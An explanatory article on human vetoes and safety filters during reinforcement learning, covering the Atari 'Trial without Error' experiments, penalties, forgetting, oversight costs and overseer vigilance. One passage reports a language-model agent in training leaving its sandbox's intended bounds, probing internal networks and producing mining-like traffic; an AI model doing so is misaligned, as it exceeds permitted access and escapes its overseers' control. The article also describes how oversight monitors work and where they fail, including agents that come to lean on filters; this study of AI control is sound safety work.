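# The cost and scalability of human vetoes during reinforcement learning

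## What a human veto during training is and when it is needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The agent learns that an action is bad by taking it, so it makes mistakes during training. These mistakes are harmless in a video game. But a car, a surgical robot or a program with write access to a live database can do irreversible damage, so even one mistake during training may be unacceptable.

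One remedy is a human veto, in which a person, the overseer, watches the agent while it trains and stops a dangerous action before it takes effect, usually replacing it with a safe one. Safety drivers in experimental self-driving cars do much the same. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues formalized the idea and tested it on agents learning to play Atari games.

### Reinforcement learning in a small grid

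*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) explains vetoes with a toy grid world. The agent starts each step on one square and moves up, down, left or right. One square is a goal worth +1, several are lava pits worth −200, and the rest are worth 0.

In the vocabulary of the field, the agent's square is the state, a move is an action, and the number that comes back after the move is the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing. Written π(a|s), it gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An episode is one run through the task, say from the starting square to the goal, after which the agent goes back to the start. The agent's aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less. This last part is discounting. From step t onwards the agent tries to maximise the return

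G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives figures for γ = 0.99: a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and as 0.84 if it needs 17. The difference is small, but it is enough to favour a short path along the edge of the lava over a longer one that keeps clear.

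Mathematically, such a problem is a Markov decision process, the tuple M = (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and γ is the discount factor. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. A Markov process assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent usually knows neither T nor R at first. A model-free agent never estimates T and only adjusts its choices based on the rewards that followed them. Saunders and colleagues point out that, without prior knowledge, such an agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received the bad reward.

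To find good actions, the agent must also explore by trying some that look bad or that it has never tried. A simple method, ε-greedy, takes the action with the best estimate most of the time and a random one with probability ε. With four moves and ε = 0.1, every move keeps a probability of at least 0.1/4, or 2.5%, however low its estimated value. An agent that stands beside a lava pit a hundred times therefore has at least a 92% chance of stepping in at least once (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰). Designers can shrink ε as training goes on, but this doesn't reduce the risk early in training, when the agent knows least.

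Learning methods also differ in whose actions they can learn from, and later results depend on this difference. Q(s, a) is the return that the agent expects after taking action a in state s. Sarsa, an on-policy method, moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. Q-learning, an off-policy method, moves it towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which uses the value of the best next action whether or not the agent takes it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the difference with a walk along a cliff. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and the agent occasionally falls off because it still explores. Sarsa includes the exploratory steps in its estimates and learns a path further from the edge. In general, on-policy methods need data from the agent's current policy, while off-policy methods can use anybody's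 actions, including a person's. If an overseer replaces the agent's action with another, an off-policy method can therefore learn from the replacement directly, while an on-policy method has to keep the action the agent chose and treat the replacement as part of the environment.

### Between the proposed and the executed action

Each training step under a veto scheme involves a proposed action and an executed action, which is the one that reaches the environment. The agent observes the state s and proposes an action a. The overseer sees both s and a, and either lets a through or replaces it with a safe action a*. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, she also overwrites the reward after a veto, so the agent receives a penalty r* instead of the reward a* earned.

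Abel and colleagues describe a variant in which no action reaches the environment when the human vetoes a move. If the agent on square 33 proposes to move right, into the lava on square 43, the human blocks the move, tells the agent that it is still on square 33, and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent can't tell that a person stepped in, because it would observe the same thing if there were a wall on that side and a large penalty for walking into it.

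Monitors for language-model agents can work at the same point. In *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), a trained monitor checks a coding agent's proposed action before it runs. Its verdicts include "allow", which leaves the action unchanged, and "hard pause", which suspends it until a person supplies the missing information or authorisation.

People can steer a learning agent in other ways too. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, distinguishes demonstrating a task, intervening in it and evaluating how the agent performs. Penalties and shutdown belong in the same comparison:

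| Form of control | What the person does | When it acts | Effect on the first catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Judges a proposed action and usually supplies a safe one | Before the action | Prevents it, if the person sees it coming |
| Penalty | Attaches a negative reward to a bad action | After the action | None |
| Demonstration | Performs the task for the agent to copy | Usually before trial and error begins | Makes it less likely |
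| Preference rating | Scores or compares behaviour that the agent has already shown | After the behaviour | None |
| Shutdown | Halts the agent altogether | At any moment | Prevents it if timely, but stops the learning as well |

A penalty is the closest alternative to a veto, but even a large one is not enough on its own, because the agent has to cause harm to receive it. The agent can also forget what the penalty taught it. Saunders explains in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) that an agent that has learned not to run people over then gathers a lot of uneventful experience, forgets the lesson, and needs new accidents to relearn it. In the 2017 Atari experiments, agents that were penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes.

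A person needs less skill to veto an agent's actions than to demonstrate the task. An overseer doesn't have to be good at Pong to guard an agent that plays it, as long as she can foresee trouble and pick a move that avoids it. Shutdown is cruder than either and creates a separate problem, because an agent might learn to seek or avoid interruptions. Researchers call an agent "safely interruptible" if it learns to do neither.

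### Catastrophes, misses and false alarms

Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophe as anything the human overseer would not accept under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For a car learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian is a catastrophe, but crawling along the road is only bad driving. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define catastrophe as irreparable harm, and their examples include serious medical errors, robotic vehicle crashes and discriminatory sentencing. The definitions mostly agree, except in the Atari work, where the researchers chose certain events to count as catastrophic. In Pong, the chosen event was the agent's paddle coming too close to the bottom of the screen, which harms nobody. The overseer's judgement is the more practical standard for running a veto scheme because she decides what to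 block.

Some catastrophes are locally avoidable, meaning that changing the last action before the event still averts them. For example, the Pong paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point in Pong is not locally avoidable, because the decisive error often came hundreds of frames earlier and no last-moment move can save the point. A veto on single actions therefore works well for keeping the paddle out of the forbidden zone but poorly for preventing lost points, which would require the overseer to understand the game many moves ahead. *StepSafe* (2026), a method for training automatic monitors of agents, uses a related notion, the "last preventable step" of a recorded run. Once harm has occurred, the monitor can earn no more credit for preventing it.

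An overseer can make two kinds of error. Her miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that she lets through. If the agent in the grid proposes 200 moves into lava and she overlooks 2 of them, the agent falls in twice and her miss rate is 1%. Her false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that she blocks. If she vetoes 500 of 10,000 harmless moves, it is 5%. The expected number of catastrophes is the miss rate times the number of dangerous proposals, so even a low miss rate can be too high. False alarms do harm more slowly, by blocking actions that the agent needs. If the overseer blocked everything, she would never miss a dangerous action, but the agent would never learn the task.

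For one simple blocking rule, Abel and colleagues bound how accurate the overseer's value estimates must be to avoid both errors. Suppose her estimate of every action's value is off by at most β, and she blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. She never blocks the best action, because she underestimates it by at most β and overestimates any rival by at most β. Any action she allows is at most 4β worse than the best one. In the lava grid, a fall lowers the return by about 200, so a person whose estimates err by less than about 50 would stop every fall and never forbid the best move. The tolerance is this large only because a catastrophe is so much worse than an ordinary failure in this example.

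### When a veto is worth having

A veto requires a person to watch the agent, and it is worth that effort only where the harm is irreversible. Plaut and colleagues observe that the standard theory of online reinforcement learning typically assumes either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts afresh with each episode, so the theory does without an overseer. Where either assumption holds, letting the agent fail takes less human effort. Saunders says in the *Q&A* that in a simulator, one can let the catastrophic action happen and intervene afterwards. Blocking may still speed up learning there if a catastrophe would end the run early or leave the agent stuck for a long time in a failed state.

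The environment also has to be slow enough for a person to act. Saunders and colleagues assume that a human needs at least a tenth of a second to process one observation, and they rule out inherently fast real-world tasks. Designers can slow down a task that runs on a computer, but this also slows the agent's learning. Even in a car, where human intervention is well established, a safety driver can struggle to notice a problem in time.

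A veto only works if the overseer can see the danger before the agent acts. She can see that a robot arm swinging towards a glass may break it. But if a command runs a script she has not read, she cannot tell whether it is dangerous, and her approval adds no safety.

The remaining condition is that the alternatives fall short, and the main alternative is simulation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, and drone controllers, trained with the help of simulation, that beat human champions in races. But simulators model friction, flexing parts, battery voltage and contact between objects imperfectly. A policy can score well by exploiting these errors, which makes it dangerous once it controls a real machine. Simulated people are even less accurate, usually simplified figures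 with fixed patterns of movement, yet safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

Aljalbout and colleagues measure the resulting loss as the performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, the difference between a policy's expected return in the simulator and in reality. Because expected returns are averages, the gap can be close to zero even when the simulator gets a rare, fatal situation wrong, so a small gap is weak evidence that the policy will avoid catastrophes.

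For agents that work on computers, the counterpart of a simulator is a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to live systems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) sets a strict rule that web agents train only in sandboxes or against mock back-ends, with a person confirming risky actions once the agent is in production. Training then needs no veto, as long as the sandbox keeps the agent isolated. *The Missing Half* (2026) reports that some sandboxes allow network access by default and that several open-source projects for training models on code use no sandbox at all. *Let It Flow* (2025), the report on the language model ROME, describes training runs in which the agent went outside the sandbox's intended bounds, trying to reach internal network resources and producing traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

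Imitation learning, the other alternative, trains a policy to copy recordings of a person doing the task. This policy is far safer than an agent that starts at random. But as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, a small deviation can lead the policy into states unlike those in the recordings, where it becomes less accurate and drifts further.

How fast an imitator's errors grow depends on the task. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, note that for discrete choices, such as words or chess moves, the error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, and a suitable training objective can sometimes remove the growth. For continuous actions, such as a robot's motor commands, they prove that in some control problems the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator exceeds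 its error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system itself damps disturbances. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or demonstrations that cover a wide spread of situations, can avoid this exponential growth. If the system is unstable, no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case from observations of the expert alone.

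Even after an agent has learned to imitate a human well, it usually goes through reinforcement learning to improve on the human's performance, and it starts exploring again. Saunders and colleagues therefore recommend imitation for starting an agent off safely, and keep the human overseer in place afterwards.

Where these conditions hold, whether a veto is practical depends on three things. The first is how many hours a person must watch before a classifier trained on their decisions, or a shield computed from a formal safety rule, can take over. The second is whether the agent learns from vetoes to avoid the danger or comes to rely on somebody catching its mistakes. The third is whether a method that worked for Pong can work for robots and for language-model agents that take many actions in a single task.

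## Running a training phase with a person who can block actions

Saunders and colleagues call their procedure Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning. A person oversees the agent for the first few hours of training, a classifier learns to imitate her decisions, and the classifier then takes over. While the person is in charge, she allows or replaces each action the agent proposes, and after a veto the agent receives a penalty instead of the reward. The software logs each state and proposed action, (s, a), with the label "blocked" or "not blocked".

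In the talk *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, co-author Evans walks through an example from Pong. The agent proposes "down" while its paddle is some way above the forbidden zone, and the overseer allows it. On the next frame the agent proposes "down" again, but the paddle is too close to the zone, so she sends "up" instead. The same action can be harmless in one state and catastrophic in the next, so each label has to cover both the state and the action. Every decision the overseer makes is also a training example, so she does no separate labelling.

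If the environment has few states, a simple table can take over from the person. Abel and colleagues store each blocked state-action pair in the table, and the person can leave once the agent has attempted every catastrophic pair once. A video game has far too many possible screens for a table, so a classifier has to generalise from the person's decisions. Saunders and colleagues hold back part of the labelled data, and the person hands over once the classifier performs well on that part. The classifier then checks every action the agent proposes, blocks those it labels as catastrophic and triggers the same penalty. It stays in place even after the agent has mastered the task, because the agent may still explore at random or forget what it learned.

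All of this happens between the agent and the environment, so the procedure works with any learning algorithm, and a classifier trained on one agent's actions can block another's.

### Choosing the safe action, the penalty and the speed

In principle the classifier should learn which safe action to substitute as well as which actions to block. Saunders and colleagues avoided the harder problem of learning substitutes by using simple rules. In Pong the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders it was the agent's own action with "fire" removed, so the ship still moved as the agent had chosen.

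A fixed rule like this needs an action that is safe wherever a block might occur. In Road Runner, a game in which a coyote chases the player, the agent had to choose again instead. If the classifier blocked an action, the action never reached the game, and the agent received the penalty and had to propose others until the classifier allowed one. To keep the agent from getting stuck, the classifier always allowed the action it rated least likely to be catastrophic, so one action could get through even when all of them were dangerous. Choosing again also requires the environment to pause until an action is allowed, so the method would not suit a moving car.

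Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) later compared such choices more systematically in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a formal safety check instead of a human overseer. They trained five learning algorithms to stabilise a simulated quadrotor. On average, replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one gave higher rewards than replacing it with the nearest safe action or offering the agent only safe actions. A random replacement adds exploration and avoids filling the agent's experience with the same action, as a fixed replacement does. But they also cite a power systems study in which a fixed fail-safe action did better than a random one, so the best choice probably depends on the task.

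The penalty has to outweigh anything the agent could gain from a catastrophe. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues set it 46 points larger than the best total score that agents achieved without oversight, and in Road Runner 15,000 points larger. They could not do this in Space Invaders because their learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, but the blocked agent still caused no catastrophes. A working veto prevents catastrophes without the penalty, which serves to make the agent propose fewer dangerous actions. Krasowski and colleagues found that adding a penalty raised the reward and reduced the number of interventions.

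When actions are continuous, the penalty can also grow with the distance between the agent's action and a safe one. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained drone controllers behind an automatic safety filter, which corrects unsafe commands as little as possible. They subtracted α‖a − a*‖² from the reward, where a is the agent's command, a* is the corrected one and α sets the weight of the penalty. This worked best of the variants they tried. Button presses in a video game have no natural distance between them, so a constant penalty is the obvious choice there.

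The overseer also has to decide how early to step in. Evans suggests blocking actions well before they become dangerous. This leaves a margin for human error and may give the classifier an easier rule to learn, but it means blocking some harmless actions.

The researchers slowed the games down only while the person was watching. She needed an average of 0.8 seconds per observation in Pong. Once the classifier took over, the games ran at the usual speed for such experiments.

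### The Atari experiments

Saunders and colleagues tested the procedure on three Atari games with two learning algorithms. For Pong and Road Runner, they used A3C, an on-policy method that directly adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions. For Space Invaders, they used Double DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates action values and learns from a replay buffer of past experience. In each game, a person oversaw a fresh agent for about 4.5 hours, then the classifier took over for 12 to 24 hours.

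| Game | Algorithm | What counted as a catastrophe | Replacement | Catastrophes under the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | "Up" | None |
| Space Invaders | Double DQN | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Same action without "fire" | None |
| Road Runner | A3C | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Agent chooses again | 0.0001 per frame |

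Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, the veto made deaths about 50 times rarer, reducing them from 5,000 to about 100 per million frames. The remaining deaths occurred because the agent found ways of dying that the classifier did not recognise. The 2018 conference version by Saunders and colleagues, an extended abstract, reports only the two games in which the veto worked completely.

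In the Space Invaders run, blocking changed the agent's behaviour and therefore the data for training the classifier. The agent starts on the left of the screen. After the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier, where it had learned that it would not receive a penalty. It rarely went under the other two barriers, so the overseer had few chances to label shots at them. The researchers estimated that collecting those examples would have taken 70 hours. Instead, they alternated the starting position between the left, centre and right until the overseer had finished, then went back to the normal start.

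Blocking could also have made the games harder to learn, because a game no longer responds consistently to the agent's choices. In Pong, for example, the paddle sometimes goes up when the agent has chosen "down". Saunders and colleagues saw no such harm compared with an agent they only penalized, and the blocked agent improved faster. In Evans's slightly less favourable account of Pong, both agents learned more slowly than an agent playing the unmodified game, and the blocked agent ended with a slightly lower score than the penalized one because the classifier blocked some safe moves.

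Abel and colleagues had found something similar in Catcher, a simplified relative of Pong, where they treated moving the paddle too fast as the catastrophe. A program, rather than a person, blocked the actions. By the end of training, an unblocked agent played almost as well as the blocked one, but its total return over the run was about five times worse because it had kept moving the paddle too fast early on.

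*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why blocking need not reduce final performance. The paper considers an ideal filter, which replaces exactly those actions after which the agent could no longer be sure of avoiding failure. It proves that if a learning algorithm finds the best policy in the filtered environment, that policy, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. In experiments with a simulated wheeled robot, a filter that checked each action by simulating its consequences allowed no violations in training, and the robot's final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered robots. The proof does not cover an overseer who blocks too much, since she may block the best action.

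### Penalties without a veto

To test whether penalties would work without blocking, Saunders and colleagues trained a comparison agent whose catastrophic actions a person blocked only at the start. After that, its catastrophic actions took effect and it was penalized for them. The agent was bound to cause some catastrophes, but they should soon have stopped because the penalties were larger than any possible gain.

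Catastrophes became much rarer than with no oversight, but their rate did not appear to be falling toward zero in any of the three games. Evans puts the total in Pong in the hundreds. The Space Invaders comparison is weaker evidence than the other two because clipping kept the penalty so small that the agent could still gain reward overall by causing a catastrophe.

There were two possible explanations for why a blocked agent that had mastered Pong still attempted catastrophes. A3C picks actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, so the agent might have chosen a bad action by chance, or it might have forgotten that the action was bad. To tell these apart, the researchers measured how often the agent attempted a catastrophe after they removed the randomness by always taking the most probable action and stopped the learning by setting the learning rate to zero.

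| Policy | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice by probability | 10⁻⁴ | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable action | 10⁻⁴ | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random choice by probability | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0 | 0 (0) |

Chance does not appear to be the main cause, because removing the randomness while the agent was still learning raised the rate more than sixfold, to about one attempt in 13 episodes. The rate fell only when learning stopped. The drop is clearest for the agent that always took the most probable action, whose rate fell from 0.079 to zero, a difference of more than four standard errors. For the agent that chose at random, the difference was only about two standard errors.

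After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability its network gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. Evans says it was low most of the time but periodically rose until the agent attempted a catastrophic action. The penalty then pushed it down again.

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned from examples it no longer sees. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) describes how it affects reinforcement learning. An agent that keeps a table of values doesn't forget, because updating the entry for one state leaves the others unchanged. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states. Once the agent avoids a danger, that danger makes up an ever smaller share of its training data, and nothing stops the agent from returning to it. A larger penalty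 doesn't help once the experiences that incurred it have left the replay buffer.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simple game. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1, moves left or right by 0.01 plus some noise, and earns a reward equal to her position. She falls off if she moves past either end. The solution is to stay high but not too close to the edge. A DQN agent quickly learns this, but with further training it starts always moving right, and it falls. Showing the agent its past catastrophes more often during training does not prevent this.

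Adding a second network that predicted how likely a catastrophe was within the next few steps did help. Lipton and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states, and stored the dangerous ones separately so that they never dropped out of the data. They reduced the agent's reward in proportion to the prediction. On the slope, the agent stopped falling within 14 runs. But the second network learns from catastrophes that have already happened, and in the Atari game Seaquest the agent's catastrophe rate stayed about the same as an ordinary agent's. Saunders and colleagues' classifier avoids forgetting more simply, because it stops learning when it takes over from the person. It can also block an action as well as penalize it.

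### Withdrawing the veto

The penalized agent still caused catastrophes after developers removed the veto and kept training it, even though a person had blocked its early attempts and it continued to receive penalties. In Pong, the guarded agent attempted about one catastrophe per 100,000 frames even after it had mastered the game. At that rate, another ten million frames without the veto would produce about 100 catastrophes. A long stretch without blocks is therefore a poor reason to remove the overseer or the classifier, because the agent forgets to avoid danger when it goes a long time without encountering any.

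Saunders is more optimistic in *Q&A with William Saunders*, where he expects the agent to eventually learn to avoid the blocked actions and then be safe to deploy. The Pong table supports this only under narrow conditions. An agent with a frozen network attempted no catastrophes when it always took its most probable action, but attempted about one every 330 episodes when it still chose actions at random. The veto can be safely switched off only after training has ended and the randomness has been removed, and only in situations that resemble those in which the agent was tested.

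Besides forgetting, another reason to keep the veto is that an agent may never learn to avoid blocked actions if it receives no penalty for them. In the filtered environment of Oh and colleagues, a dangerous proposal earns the same reward as its safe replacement, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one. An optimal policy could propose dangerous actions all the time and rely on the filter to correct them, so their guarantee holds only if the same filter stays on in deployment. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also warn that an agent can grow dependent on its filter. They recommend penalties to reduce this dependence, but they assume in their own work that the filter stays.

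Robotics researchers have continued to take this approach. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that train and operate behind the same learned filter, and calls this critical to its method. Because the filter is always there, the robot can learn strategies that rarely trigger it.

### Limits of the Atari design

The zero-catastrophe results come from favourable conditions. The researchers decided what would count as a catastrophe, and for Pong and Space Invaders they deliberately chose events that a classifier could easily learn to recognise. The blocks also did little to hinder the agent. Human players of Space Invaders can shoot a slit through their own barrier and attack from behind it. The veto would have forbidden this strategy, but the agent did not appear to use it.

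All the catastrophes were locally avoidable, meaning a last-moment block could prevent them, so the overseer never had to think more than a moment ahead. Evans gives the example of a truck speeding on a slippery road, where a last-moment block would come too late. He says the method would probably also fail in some Atari games, where avoiding every death while still scoring points would take very good play from the start.

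The catastrophes also occurred early in each game, so the agent ran into them within the first hours, while a person was watching. If the catastrophes in Road Runner had occurred only on Level 2, the overseer would have had to keep watching until the agent got there. Saunders and colleagues expect this would have increased her work by orders of magnitude.

The overseers were Saunders and Sastry themselves, who had helped design the experiment, knew exactly which events to block and had strong reasons to pay attention for four and a half hours. Their record is weak evidence of how many dangerous actions a hired overseer would miss after weeks of watching an agent that rarely does anything wrong.

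## Estimating the hours of human attention

In Pong, about four and a half hours of human watching was enough to train a reliable classifier, but only because the agent attempted catastrophes often. Saunders and colleagues derive a formula that shows how the hours required depend on the frequency of these attempts.

The overseer has to watch until she has labelled enough observations to train the classifier. If she takes t seconds on average to judge one observation and has to judge N_all of them, the cost in time is C = t × N_all. Most of these observations are harmless, and what the classifier runs short of is examples of attempted catastrophes. Suppose it needs N of them, and let ρ be the number of observations she judges for each catastrophe she sees, so that ρ = N_all / N. Substituting ρN for N_all gives

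C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, the overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each observation (t), saw one catastrophe per 166 observations on average (ρ), and collected 120 catastrophes (N). Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. She judged roughly 20,000 observations in total, and each catastrophe took a little over two minutes of watching to find.

### Why a safer agent costs more to oversee

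The Pong agent took little time to oversee because it was new and kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this reliably, perhaps because it had trained in a similar game, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or 22 hours per example. The total is about 110 days of watching around the clock, or 333 eight-hour days.

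A developer might still want a classifier for such an agent, because caution learned in one environment may not carry over to another. But the better the agent behaves, the longer the overseer waits for each example. The penalty after each veto lengthens the wait by teaching the agent to stop proposing the actions she needs to label. Labels therefore take the least time to collect at the start of training. A language-model agent is usually competent before its reinforcement learning begins, so its overseer may never get this early period of frequent examples. She may also need minutes rather than fractions of a second to judge one action.

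### The estimate for Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a large set of rooms and dies if she walks off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues consider what it would take to prevent every such fall. They assume that an agent of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the different rooms with ledges, and the overseer would have to watch until then. Here the agent's slow exploration determines the cost, however few examples the classifier needs. They conclude that the job would take a person "at least a year". The answer depends on t:

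| Seconds per frame (t) | Total hours | Watching around the clock | One person working 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,778 | 116 days | 1.4 years |
| 0.3 | 8,333 | 347 days | 4.2 years |
| 0.8 | 22,222 | 2.5 years | 11.1 years |

The estimate of "at least a year" holds for someone working normal hours even if t is at its minimum of a tenth of a second, but for someone who never sleeps it holds only if t is above 0.32 seconds. At the Pong overseer's pace, a year is far too low. If the agent chose an action only on every fourth frame, as the Space Invaders agent did, the overseer would have 25 million decisions to judge, and every figure in the table would fall to a quarter of its value.

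### Ways to lower the cost

A classifier that learns from fewer examples reduces N. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues tested this in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), using a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. They trained one classifier on human vetoes of a model-free agent, and another on vetoes of an agent that planned its moves with a learned model of the environment. After 500 steps of human oversight, the planning agent's classifier was right 78% of the time, and the model-free agent's was right 57% of the time. After 2,000 steps, the figures were 100% and 86%. Both caught nearly all dangerous actions from the start, so the gain was mostly fewer false alarms. The researchers think the planning agent's more random exploration gave its classifier more varied examples.

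A small training set is risky because the test set is usually small too and can fail to reveal misses. If a classifier catches all 30 dangerous actions in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence). In the grid world, the planning agent's classifier caught every dangerous action in the test after 1,000 steps of oversight, but the agent that trained behind it ended up in the water 22 times.

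Seeking out catastrophes early reduces ρ. If every tenth observation in Pong had been an attempted catastrophe, the overseer would have finished in 16 minutes. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first, or training an agent in simulation to look for catastrophes. This should not increase the expected number of accidents, because the overseer needs to see 120 dangerous proposals either way. If she misses 1% of them, she should expect about one accident, whether the proposals come within 16 minutes or over 110 days. A more serious risk is that deliberate attempts look different from the agent's later mistakes, so the classifier learns to recognise the attempts but not the mistakes.

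Explanations could also reduce N. If the overseer said why an action was catastrophic as well as marking it, the classifier might learn from fewer examples. Only the catastrophes would need explanations. Suppose an explanation takes 30 seconds and halves the number of examples needed in Pong. The overseer would then spend 2.2 hours watching and half an hour explaining, instead of 4.4 hours watching. With the careful agent, she waits 22 hours for each example, so another 30 seconds hardly matters. Saunders and colleagues propose this without testing it, and it would save no time if the classifier couldn't use the explanations.

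More efficient agents can raise or lower the cost. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that explored faster would reach all the ledges sooner, so the overseer would have fewer frames to watch. In Pong, a faster learner would stop attempting catastrophes sooner, which would raise ρ. An agent that learns a model of its environment might predict a catastrophe without attempting it, much as chemists avoid substances that nobody has been exposed to, but the model would have to be right about situations the agent has never visited.

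Reusing a classifier spreads the human time over several agents. The Pong classifier blocked every catastrophe for A3C agents with different networks, for a Double DQN agent, and for an agent that had previously received rewards for entering the forbidden zone. If ten agents share one classifier, the 4.4 hours come to about 26 minutes each. Pong is an easy case, though, because the paddle can enter the zone in only a few ways. In a richer environment, a new agent may reach situations that the overseer never saw while supervising the old one.

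The overseer could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger, as long as the rule for calling her back never misses a new kind of catastrophe.

### Costs outside the formula

The formula includes the overseer's time but not the time the agent loses while waiting. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so if each observation was one frame, the 4.4 hours of oversight in Pong covered less than six minutes of normal play. A delay of a few hours is acceptable when training on a computer, but overseeing 100 million frames would delay training by years.

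The estimate also uses an average for t, but a veto has to arrive in time on every step. An overseer who usually needs 0.8 seconds will sometimes need two. A game can be paused until she responds, but a moving robot keeps moving in the meantime. Hiring more people to share the hours doesn't make any of them react faster.

Checking the labels also takes human time, which was well spent in Road Runner. After an early classifier failed, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of its 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, for about 7% more human time. Twenty minutes allows only 0.06 seconds per frame, so they cannot have judged every frame again. For Road Runner and Space Invaders, they reviewed whole episodes and looked for frames where the classifier disagreed with the human label. This method finds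 isolated mistakes but may miss errors the overseer made consistently, because the classifier will have learned them too.

### Attention during long monitoring

The formula also assumes that the overseer is as reliable in her last hour as in her first. Psychologists have doubted this since 1948, when Norman Mackworth published experiments on Royal Air Force observers. They watched a clock hand for two hours and reported when it made a double jump, and they missed more jumps after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews later research. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes.

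An experiment by Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, closely resembles a veto task. Participants watched dots move towards an object in the middle of a screen. Most dots turned away by themselves, but when one didn't, the participant had to press a button to deflect it before it hit the object. When half of the relevant dots needed deflecting, the miss rate fell with practice from 29% to about 17%. When only 6% needed deflecting, the miss rate rose from 40% to 76% over about half an hour. The 76% figure is imprecise because each block in that condition contained only two dots that needed deflecting, but the miss rates in the two conditions clearly moved in opposite directions.

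Rare targets are also easier to miss, regardless of how long someone has been watching. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. In Pong, 0.6% of the overseer's observations were catastrophes, and with the careful agent the share would have been 0.001%. A safer agent therefore makes labels less reliable as well as more time-consuming to collect. The forbidden zone in Pong is much easier to see than a weapon in an X-ray image, so the Atari overseers probably missed far less than 30% of catastrophes.

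*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications to find out why people miss rare targets. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, and this threshold shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless item did not reliably change. Small studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the figure. Professionals such as radiologists showed no reliable difference from novices, which suggests that hiring experts would not solve the problem. The shift was larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. An overseer gets this kind of feedback all the time, when she allows an action and sees that nothing bad happens.

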